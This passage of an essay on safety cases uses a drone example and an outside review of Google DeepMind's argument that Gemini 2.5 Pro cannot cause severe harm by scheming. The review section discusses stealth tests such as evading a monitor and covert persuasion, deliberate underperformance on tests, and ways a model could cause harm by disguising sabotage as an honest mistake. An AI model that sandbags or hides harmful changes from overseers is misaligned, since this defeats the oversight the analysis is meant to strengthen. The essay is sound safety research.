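Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example is a system designed to survive two faults on one mission. More than two could occur. The assurance case could include an assumption that this won't happen, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach a defeater and accept it as a residual doubt, because this acknowledges the problem more openly. Experience with similar missions can show how often three faults occur. There is no comparable record of how often a list of ways to misuse a drone turns out to be incomplete, so accepting the defeater "the list of routes has gaps" is a much less informed decision.

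Bloomfield and Rushby combine doubts by adding them. If a claim follows from its supporting claims and side-claim, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability of this is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, whether or not they are independent. Suppose the drone company is 97% confident in the tracker claim, 97% in the beacon claim, and 80% in the side-claim about routes. The doubts are 3%, 3% and 20%, so its confidence in the top claim should be at least 74%. (If the three claims are independent, multiplying the confidences gives about 75%.) Better inspections could add at most six percentage points to the 74%, because the other 20 points of doubt concern routes.

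By the same rule, a 10% doubt about whether the list of causes in C8.x of the cyber template is complete takes ten percentage points off the guaranteed confidence in each of the seven claims above it, including the top one, in addition to any reduction from other doubts.

Small doubts also add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each. When they used illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main supporting claims and included the doubts about the side-claims, the guaranteed confidence came out below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the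 absolute values, and use them mainly to decide where more work is needed. The drone figures are helpful for that purpose even if the 80% is little more than a guess.

There is a further assumption behind the addition. When Bloomfield and Rushby derive their limit on the total risk from residual doubts, they suppose that the authors have correctly identified all of them. Without that supposition, the limit needs another term:

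P(top claim is false) ≤ sum of the recorded doubts + P(some unrecorded doubt is correct)

The recorded doubts may come to 5%, but we can infer very little about the last term from that. Leaving the term out sets it to zero, which again treats unrecorded doubts as if they didn't exist. A company could include a general doubt, such as "there are routes we have not thought of", and give it a probability, as with the 20% above. This figure would be rough, but less misleading than zero.

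Barrett and colleagues run into this difficulty with the doubt about whether monitoring would detect a novel cyberattack in time. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and severity of attacks whose nature it doesn't know. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which would mean arguing that the damage stays tolerable even if an unforeseen attack succeeds. That seems sensible where possible, though it replaces the claim that the system can't do something with a claim about what happens if it does.

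The people who make the decision also need to know about accepted doubts, since the top claim reads "true" with or without them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers finish with a sentencing statement, a signed judgment that includes which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove them wrong. One permitted verdict is that "the case is insufficient to make a judgment". A reviewer of the drone case who thinks the list of routes was never properly searched could choose this verdict, even if the company has accepted the doubt and the tool shows no open questions.

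## An outside review of Google DeepMind's inability case

The cyber template isn't about a real model, but in May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability case, with test results, for a model that people were using. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer doesn't share.

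### The argument and the tests

To cause severe harm by scheming, they argued, a model would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing relevant facts about itself and its surroundings, using them, and looking for more. They then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. In symbols:

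harm → stealth ∧ awareness

¬stealth ∨ ¬awareness

therefore ¬harm

This is valid, and it doesn't require listing every way a scheming model could do harm. The first line states a requirement common to every route, like the rule that the drone needs five minutes of power to follow somebody. But an engineer can support that rule by measuring a battery, whereas Phuong and colleagues supported the stealth requirement mainly with an analogy to employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, they appealed to expert consensus.

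The second line rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests involve tasks such as covering up an action, getting past a monitor and influencing someone's decision unnoticed. Most of the awareness tests check whether a model can detect that its own setup is preventing it from finishing a task, and change the setup. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level of either ability that would call for extra precautions.

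The argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it can still hold if the developer is wrong about the other. Suppose the developer is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But both conclusions come from the same kind of test, and a model that deliberately underperformed could invalidate both. If the conclusions are either both right or both wrong, the chance is 20%. Neither figure includes doubt about the first line, and no test of Gemini can reduce that doubt.

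### The reviewers and the missing definition

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett also led the 2025 work on confidence in the cyber case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. To counter the developer's confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to the company's clarification of the top claim before they started and its chance to comment on a draft near the end.

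The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented, and they found many departures from its rules. Some of these are matters of form and wouldn't worry anyone who prefers another method. But Phuong and colleagues never defined "severe harm", which is a problem under any method. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers left the exact threshold to society. The company understandably doesn't want to decide this for everyone, but it could still have stated which harms its own argument covers. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

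Most of the review's more important findings concern the routes to harm, the system's configurations or the period for which the claim holds, all of which DeepMind treated as closed.

### Routes to harm that need little stealth

The claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth implies that no route to such harm works without it. DeepMind's diagram supports this with the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and lists threat modelling and examples as the evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with an analogy to employees. The sources on situational awareness were also insufficient. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. Another also describes ways a misaligned model could fail without any situational awareness.

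The reviewers then chose two accidents as counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, the people responsible had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed. Neither accident required much skill at concealment.

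Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike is well above the threshold and refutes the claim about humans as DeepMind worded it.

The CrowdStrike outage is less clear as evidence about scheming, because it was an accident. A schemer would have to find a change that does enormous damage and get someone to accept it, and an accident can't show how difficult that is. But a deliberate fault that looks like an honest mistake should pass the same checks about as easily as an honest mistake would. Its author only has to hide its purpose until the change takes effect, which requires some stealth, but probably much less than the best humans are capable of. So the example gives good reason to doubt that a schemer needs the level of stealth DeepMind set, but not that it needs some stealth.

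The reviewers mention a third case only in passing, though it may be their best. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that one of its traders had concealed. His deception was deliberate and covert, as scheming would be. DeepMind could reply that the trader must have been one of the few people skilled enough to get past ordinary oversight. But if the only evidence of his exceptional skill is that he got away with it for a while, no example could count against the premise.

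How strong the examples are also depends on which claim they are meant to refute. The text of DeepMind's paper is mostly about harm through scheming, but the top claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a strong counter-example to the broad claim, since a misaligned model can also write a bad update by mistake.

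The reviewers also worked out some routes of their own. In one scenario, an engineer lets the model change the settings of a live service, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and a normal rise in traffic brings down cloud services that hospitals and airlines depend on. The model must be able to write code, but stealth and situational awareness are helpful rather than necessary. The scenario came from a brainstorming session, and the reviewers' rating of "moderately plausible" is only a judgement. Still, one workable route that doesn't require stealth or situational awareness is enough to refute a premise about all routes.

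Google's own summary in *Gemini 2.5* has a similar gap. It covers four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deceptive alignment. It reports that the model reached no critical level in any area, and concludes that the model is "therefore" unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. That follows only if no other areas matter. The reviewers point out that the framework leaves out harm from mistakes, from interactions among many AI systems, and from the combination of a human misuser and a scheming model.

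### The tested model and the deployed system

Phuong and colleagues did not specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and surrounding software, so the reviewers sketched a plausible deployed system with eleven components. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

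The other components matter because they can supply what the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes saved from earlier sessions. Most of the awareness tests consisted of a single session, so they would miss anything a model pieces together over weeks. The surrounding software might also divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, so the model would need less stealth. As in the example of the drone and the laptop, DeepMind tested a small set of configurations C and drew a conclusion about a larger one.

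The reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each of DeepMind's claims:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on these tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
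| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence gives moderate support to claims about what the model did on DeepMind's tasks and weak support to claims about what it would be unable to do in use. The reviewers considered giving likelihood ratios but decided the numbers would be too subjective, which seems right for evidence of this kind.

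They had several reasons for the low ratings. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check nearly the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The difference is large. If a model failed eleven unrelated tests, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tests it could pass would be about 24%. With three tests, the bound is about 63%. (Gemini also passed two of the eleven, so even these bounds would be too low for it.)

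The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim. A third was hard to interpret because a model could fail it through poor planning. The remaining two counted slightly against the claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, although the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

A more radical objection is that no set of such tests could be enough. The reviewers note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure. The standard comes from industries where engineers can also analyse the design, and applying it strictly would rule out every inability case that rests on testing a model from outside. That may be correct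 for the most dangerous functions, but it is a criticism of the whole method and has little to do with DeepMind's particular tests.

### Four months, and the rest of a model's life

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Having a time limit is a strength, but the reviewers complain that DeepMind tied it to the calendar rather than to anything measurable, such as a score or a change in the model's tools.

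Google was also working to improve the abilities that its safety case relied on the model lacking. Planning, creativity and understanding what other people are thinking make a model more useful, but they also make it better at stealth. A claim meant to hold for four months therefore needs an estimate of how fast these abilities are growing and a margin large enough to cover that growth. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds meant to provide such a margin until the next round of tests, but the reviewers wanted the safety case itself to state what would make it invalid.

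Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue more broadly that people who write safety cases for frontier AI present a system as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". This phrase describes the closed-world step in an inability argument well. They point out that the safety case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, with test flights as only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to gather evidence over a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to retirement.

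For an inability claim, such evidence could include a record that the developer removed material about weapons from the training data. This would help because it doesn't share the weaknesses of a test, which the model might fail for reasons other than inability. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because nobody can yet calculate what a large model will learn from a given set of documents the way an engineer can calculate how much force a propeller blade will withstand.

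Feakins and colleagues also find a notational fault in the cyber template. The claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Anyone who had to write that argument would probably have noticed how little the evidence supports the claim. Their own example has a related gap. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it supports this by addressing two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and dangerous knowledge about weapons. They offer it only as an illustration, but a developer who copied it would need to add a claim that there are no other hazardous events.

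### What DeepMind had already conceded

DeepMind published its tests and a list of reasons to doubt its own argument. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters in their check of the argument's logic and credit ten of them to DeepMind. For example, Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged that a model might act too fast for its overseers, that later software might bring out more ability, that the model might have underperformed on purpose, and that the tests might be too specific. They also advised readers to take their human baselines "with a pinch of salt".

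About half of the ten defeaters that the reviewers added concern configurations, in particular the possibility that the deployed system gives the model information, access or stealth that it didn't have in testing. DeepMind's researchers were well aware that their tests were imperfect, but they seem to have thought less about how the tested configuration might differ from the deployed one. This is some evidence that outside reviewers can help find problems that developers give less attention.

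DeepMind maintained that its conclusion would hold in the near future despite the doubts it had listed. It didn't estimate how much risk those doubts posed or explain why that risk was acceptable, as Assurance 2.0 requires for a residual doubt. Whether this was a serious failing depends on what the document was for. The reviewers could not find out whether it informed the decision to release the model or was a piece of research. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the release, but a later version of Google's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

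The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision, but stressed that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. If the case was only research, it is hard to blame DeepMind for omitting a hazard log or a detailed description of the deployed system. The objections to the first premise matter either way, because they concern whether the conclusion follows.

### A customer tries to use the argument

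In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a team that again included Barrett and Bloomfield tried out DeepMind's case by imagining a company, RobotCorp, whose robots share factories and laboratories with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots, and hopes to include DeepMind's case in its own, as engineers do with the safety documents for a bought-in part.

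The case was a poor fit for RobotCorp. DeepMind had argued only about use inside Google. The reviewers estimated that the harm DeepMind considered began at $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to avoid losses above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The doubts about the argument were also unresolved.

The team's most important objection is that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case. An inability claim has to hold even without safeguards, but DeepMind's first premise assumes that oversight is in place. How much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching, and if nobody is watching, it needs none. A customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it, so the premise may be false for the customer even if it is true at Google.

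The reworked case sets a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. The team allots half of this to harm from human malice and splits the rest equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The claim covers a stated model version, its added software and its permissions, and any change to these requires new checks. The team admits it had no derivation for the target.

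The case relies on DeepMind's inability argument, checks on the code, and physical limits on the robots to keep scheming within its share. The team recommends dropping the inability argument from the next version. Eleven of the 18 defeaters in the team's summary table concern that branch, and it makes little sense for a safety case to rely on an argument that is described as flawed elsewhere in the same case. The team also doubts that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models, and cites the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in their 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

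Dropping the branch seems right for RobotCorp, but it leaves a lot of work to do. The team had no evidence yet that the code checks work, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the safeguards. The team also remarks that a genuine inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers if somebody could produce one.

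The reworked case still contains an inability claim, but now it is about the robot. Motors too weak to injure anyone are a limit like the drone's battery, and they stay too weak whether the code is correct, careless or written by a scheming model. But a robot that lifts car doors has to be strong enough to hurt someone, so the company would need another argument for that robot.

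## Limiting the claim to stated configurations and revising it

The imagined robot company tied its safety case to one version of the model, with stated software and permissions, and planned new checks after any change. The drone company can limit its inability claim in the same way. It may be able to support a claim of the form "in configurations C, within budget b, until date or event t, the drone cannot do f", but it is unlikely to be able to support the broader claim "the drone cannot follow a person".

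C and b come from the definition of capability. The claim also needs the time limit t because procedures get cheaper. Write costᵤ(p) for what procedure p costs at time u, including the cost of finding it. The bounded claim is then:

For every time u before t, every c ∈ C and every p with costᵤ(p) ≤ b, S does not do f in c under p.

C is a fixed list here, so if a customer installs new software, the drone is no longer in C, but the claim remains true. The claim can become false over time only if a cost falls.

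This suggests a rough way to choose the date. Suppose the fastest known way to make the drone follow someone takes 400 hours of work, the budget is 40 hours, and the work required halves every six months. The method will then fit into the budget after about 20 months, and a cautious company might let its claim lapse after ten. The halving rate is a guess, though, and the calculation leaves out methods that nobody knows yet, so the claim also needs a list of events that end it early. The report of the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster similarly called for operators to update safety cases both at regular intervals and after any major change of circumstances, as *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) recounts.

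### The drone claim with its limits

Suppose the company stops selling the drone and leases it to survey firms instead. It also redesigns the autopilot, which now takes a complete route before take-off and accepts only one command during the flight, to return and land. C contains hardware revision B with software version 4.2, in any of its settings, plus a tablet from the company for loading routes. The budget is 40 hours of work and $500. The argument fits into a short tree:

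```
TOP CLAIM: until 31 March 2027, nobody can make a leased drone
follow a walker within 40 hours of work and $500
│
├─ ROUTES: to follow a walker, the flight controls need
│    information about the walker's position during the flight
│    Reopen if: anyone describes or films another way
│
├─ PARTS: the inventory lists everything in C that can pass
│    information to the flight controls during the flight
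│    Reopen if: anyone finds an unlisted part, program or link
│
├─ INSPECTION: nobody can use a listed item to pass on the
│    walker's position within the budget
│    Reopen if: anyone publishes a new attack on a listed item
│
└─ CONFIGURATIONS: nobody can take a leased drone out of C
     within the budget
     Reopen if: the company changes the hardware or software,
     or a drone turns up in a configuration outside C
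```

The first three branches support the bounded claim about C, and the fourth connects C to the drones that customers are flying. Without the fourth branch, the bounded claim could be true but useless to people living near a building site.

A reviewer could refute the routes claim by reasoning alone. Some people walk their dog along the same path at the same time every morning. A stalker could load that path as the route, set the speed to 1.4 metres per second, and launch the drone as the walker sets out. In five minutes the walker covers 420 metres. If the stalker's guess about the speed is wrong by 5%, the drone ends up 21 metres from the walker, who is still in the picture if it covers 50 metres of ground. The flight controls receive no information about the walker's position during the flight.

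The company could narrow f to people who turn where they like, but it would then have to tell the neighbours that the claim no longer covers anyone with a fixed routine. It could also change the drone, for example by making it reject routes outside the site's boundaries. Either way, the company has to reopen only the routes branch in response to the reviewer's idea, and the inspection reports remain valid.

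Somebody has to be in a position to notice each event. The company's engineers will know when they release new software, but a new way to follow people might appear first on a hobbyists' forum or in a police report. If nobody at the company reads these sources, the fixed date at least limits how long an outdated claim can last.

The description of C can also have gaps. *Ontological Foundations for Deterministic Assurance Context Construction and Governed AI Reasoning*, a 2026 paper about security audits, gives the example of a cloud service that declares an outside storage provider without stating whether the provider encrypts the data. An auditor may fill in the likely answer without noticing. The paper proposes a formal record in which each missing but required fact becomes an explicit gap, attached to the item and property it concerns. These gaps limit which claims people may accept. If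 the drone company hasn't recorded whether its tablets accept other apps, the entry should be "unknown" and the configurations claim should wait for the answer.

### A limit that every configuration shares

C is easiest to handle when the claim holds for the same physical reason throughout it. Suppose a prison near one of the building sites worries that the drone could carry a 3-kilogram parcel over the wall. Gravity pulls on each kilogram with a force of about 9.8 newtons, so the parcel weighs 3 × 9.8 = 29.4 newtons. To hold it in the air, the drone's motors must push upwards at least that hard:

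hovers with the parcel → thrust ≥ 29.4 newtons

If the motors together cannot produce more than 20 newtons of thrust, the drone cannot lift the parcel, even ignoring the drone's own weight. This holds whatever software is installed, so C can include every possible program, and the budget for programming can be unlimited. The margin is also comfortable, because the motors would have to be 47% stronger just to balance the parcel's weight.

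The argument requires the 20 newtons to be a limit of the hardware. The motors might be able to produce 45 newtons at full current, with the firmware, the software built into the drone, limiting them to 20. The data sheet could list 20 whether the limit comes from the hardware or the firmware. If the drone weighs 1.2 kilograms, it and the parcel together weigh about 41 newtons, so changing the firmware would be enough to let the drone lift the parcel. An engineer can check whether the hardware sets the limit by connecting the motors directly to a full battery and measuring the thrust, and should repeat the measurement with the strongest battery and largest propellers that C allows.

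The physical limit also applies only to a single drone without added wings. Wings provide lift, so an aeroplane can stay up with less thrust than its weight. Each drone has about 8.2 newtons of thrust left after lifting itself, so four tied to the same parcel have about 33 newtons, which is enough to lift it.

Industrial safety engineers already prefer limits of this kind. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the order of precedence in EN ISO 12100, a standard for machinery. Designers first remove the hazard or limit it by design, for instance with a less powerful engine. Then they add protective mechanisms, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down, and they rely on warnings to users only after that.

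Adler and Klaes also point out that a robot arm with limited speed and force does less work. Similarly, a drone that cannot lift a parcel cannot lift a heavy survey camera. Some functions, such as following a walker, have no suitable limit because a survey drone needs the same camera and battery.

### Controlling which configurations occur

The other way to make C small is to control how the drone changes. The company can remove components, such as the radio that used to accept steering commands. It can make the drone run only programs digitally signed with the company's secret key. It can also use attestation, in which a protected chip computes a fingerprint of the installed software and sends it to the company in a signed report. If the fingerprint doesn't match version 4.2, the company knows the drone has left C.

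Removing a component comes closest to a physical limit, but its strength depends on the budget. If the radio's socket is still on the circuit board and a replacement radio costs $30, someone could undo the removal in perhaps an hour. If the drone needs a new circuit board and new firmware to use a radio, the removal may last the full 40 hours.

Signatures and attestation don't reduce what the hardware can do, so the configurations branch is now a control argument that nobody can, within the budget, make the drone run unapproved software. The company has to protect its signing key and count its own mistakes, like Nvidia's with its signed driver, among the ways a drone can leave C.

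Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. A stalker who transmits false satellite positioning signals could steer the drone by misleading it about its location, while every fingerprint still matched. The inventory should therefore list the satellite receiver as something that passes information to the flight controls. The company shouldn't count a drone as compliant just because it hasn't reported a problem. If 1,900 of 2,000 leased drones report version 4.2 and the other 100 haven't been online for a month, the company knows the software of only 1,900 drones.

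### Radio approvals in the United States

Regulators have dealt with changeable products for decades, including radios whose software can change what they transmit. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), or a body it designates, has to approve most transmitters before anyone markets them. Under the older rules, a manufacturer needed a new approval to change an approved transmitter's frequency, power or modulation (the way the signal carries information). According to the FCC, the manufacturer also had to relabel the radio with a new identification number, which could be too burdensome for radios that people can reprogram in the field.

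In 2001 the FCC introduced a separate procedure for software-defined radios. The FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) defines these as radios in which a software change alone can alter the frequency range, modulation type or maximum output power. The manufacturer keeps the existing approval but must report such a change. *Changes in certificated equipment*, as in force in June 2026 in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a description of the change and test results showing that the radio still complies with the new software loaded. Nobody may load the software until the manufacturer receives an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable.

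A companion rule, eCFR's *Software defined radios* (2005), requires manufacturers to take steps to ensure that only approved software can be loaded into the radio and that users cannot operate it outside the approved frequencies, power and modulation. Manufacturers may use signatures, a private network for authenticated users, or checks in the hardware, and they must describe their method when they apply for approval. The rule covers any radio whose software the manufacturer designed for others to modify or expects them to modify. The FCC's reason, given in *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2007), is that such radios pose a higher risk of interference.

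An FCC approval therefore covers a stated set of configurations, together with safeguards that keep the radio within that set. A software change that doesn't affect emissions requires no filing, and people other than the manufacturer may make it. Changes to the basic circuits that determine frequency require a new approval. A manufacturer can't use the simplified procedure for software changes if it has already changed the radio's hardware or other features in a way that worsened its reported performance, so the two kinds of change don't accumulate under one approval.

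This works well because the regulator cares about a few quantities that instruments can measure. The approval doesn't cover other functions, so if somebody adds tracking software to the drone's computer without affecting its radio signals, the radio rules don't require anyone to report it. A drone company that wants a similar approval system for the drone's ability to follow people would have to choose its own measurable quantities, such as which kinds of information reach the flight controls.

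### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some that use biometric data, to complete a conformity assessment before the systems go on the market. The assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user simply continues to use the modified system.

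The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats a system as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change "may affect the compliance" of the system, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The word "may" is helpful because a provider that doesn't know whether a change affects compliance can't treat it as harmless just because no problem has appeared.

Systems that keep learning while in use are an exception. Changes from this learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. In effect, C includes every state that the system can reach by learning. This works well for a drone that adjusts its camera exposure within fixed limits. Describing in advance everything that a large language model might learn from its users would be much harder.

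Only a change to the system or its purpose triggers a new assessment, so some of the events in the drone's tree do not. For example, no new assessment is triggered when somebody publishes a new way to misuse an unchanged system. And if a change gives a system a dangerous ability unrelated to its purpose or to the Act's requirements, the provider may see no reason for a new assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, including Article 43, in July 2026, so the wording above may be out of date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the duties for high-risk systems now start 12 to 16 months later than planned.

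### Certificates with conditions

Reassessing a whole system after every change is impractical when machines join and leave it while it runs, as in a factory where robots from several makers share the floor. A conditional safety certificate suits such open, adaptive systems better. The maker guarantees a property of its component only under stated conditions.

Adler and Klaes describe assurance cases built in this way. One component might report whether a worker is in a certain area, and its maker guarantees that the report is correct if the information the component receives is free of certain faults. The sensor's maker then has to guarantee that the information is free of those faults. Other components cannot meet every condition. For example, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so the people who run the factory may have to restrict what workers wear.

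McGeorge and Glomsrud write such a certificate as a contract with a set of assumptions and a guarantee. The argument for each component refers to its assumptions without specifying which other component will satisfy them. If someone replaces a component, engineers have to check that the new one meets its guarantee and that this guarantee still satisfies the assumptions that depend on it. They can leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

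For the drone, the contract might be that it cannot follow a walker if no connected device sends it positions during the flight. When somebody connects a device without a certificate, the condition is unproved, so the company should suspend the guarantee until it knows more. A system that checked only for devices known to break the condition would accept the laptop. The contract also doesn't help if its list of assumptions is incomplete. This list would be incomplete because the stalker with the preloaded route meets the condition and the drone still follows the walker.

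### Finishing the argument while the system runs

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for software that changes its own configuration. Engineers write part of the assurance case before the system goes into service, with placeholders for what they cannot yet know, and the software fills these in after each change.

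One of their examples is an unmanned underwater vehicle that takes ocean measurements. Its sensors may slow down or fail, and a controller responds by choosing a new speed for the vehicle and switching sensors on or off. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measuring rate, it must stop the vehicle.

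Before the mission, engineers can prove that the controller never gets stuck and that the stopping rule always holds, but not that the vehicle will take enough measurements, because that depends on how the sensors behave in the water. During the mission, the controller therefore measures how the sensors are behaving, updates its mathematical model of the vehicle, and uses it to find a configuration that meets the requirements. The calculation becomes evidence that fills a placeholder in the assurance case. Each change produces a new version of the case, which auditors can read later. A human operator can approve major changes before they are made.

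This could greatly reduce the number of configurations that need checking. The drone with 20 settings has over a million configurations, but a controller only has to check the one it is about to enter. The stopping rule is also a sensible way to handle a missing proof, because the vehicle stops, or in a drone's case could land, until somebody knows more.

However, the saving depends on the check coming before the change and on the controller making every change itself. A customer can connect a laptop without going through the controller. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the system under control and its requirements are correct, so their method doesn't look for parts or routes missing from the model. It can keep a bounded claim up to date as the configuration changes, but engineers still have to establish the completeness claims in advance.

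### Hosted AI models, tools and fine-tuning

An AI developer's control over C depends on how it offers the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or programming interface. Releasing the weights means publishing the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy.

| How people get the model | What C has to include | What reopens the claim |
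|---|---|---|
| Hosted, text only | Every prompt, and any software users build around the interface | A new model version, more computing per answer, a better method for using the model |
| Hosted, with tools | The same, with every available combination of tools | A new tool or data connection |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Every model that customers can train within the service's limits | Higher limits or a better training method |
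| Released weights | Whatever anyone can build within the budget | Any of these, but the developer can no longer respond by withdrawing the model |

Even in the first row, the developer doesn't control everything. It decides which model answers and how long the answers can be, but users can write their own memory features and run thousands of attempts. The developer can at least limit the number of requests and switch the service off. It also has to protect the weights, because theft would move the model from the first row to the last.

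Every new tool that users can switch on and off doubles the number of combinations. A test with all the tools switched on can miss what a model could do with fewer, because a long list of tools can distract it. The developer should therefore also test smaller sets, starting with tools that provide something the model lacks and would need to perform the dangerous function.

The legal test for whether fine-tuning creates a new model is a poor guide to whether an old test result still applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.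 According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold.

A third is very high for an inability claim, since the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A modification could therefore use a thirtieth of the legal threshold and still make the developer's test results obsolete. The Commission set the threshold to decide who owes which legal duties, and a small firm that adapts a model for its customers might reasonably want a high one. An assurance case needs a different trigger, such as any fine-tuning on material related to the dangerous function.

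*EU Commission* (2025), by another law firm, Orrick, notes that fine-tuning by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, however large the change. It is therefore especially important that the developer's duties respond to changes within the same model.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires after a change

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a company that has signed the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what safety margins the company has allowed. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. These conditions are the events in t, and a company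 could make them quite exact. For example, if its model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks and the danger threshold is 20, the company could commit to reopening the case if any method raises the score to 16.

Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the stated conditions has come about;
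- the model's capabilities have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power when it answers;
- people use the model differently or have built it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments cast doubt on the original tests or provide much better ones.

This covers more than "substantial modification" does, because the last two examples can apply even when nobody has changed the model. For example, a new way of organising a model's memory would count if it showed that the old tests had missed something important.

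If a company deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it has to finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. For other grounds for updating the report, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. Some delay is unavoidable because nobody can assess a discovery before it happens, but people keep using the model in the meantime. A company could shorten this period by deciding in advance which features it will switch off while it investigates.

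The Code also sets a regular date. For its most capable models on the market, a company has to send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report. (There are further exceptions for models that a more capable one will replace within a month, and for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model.)

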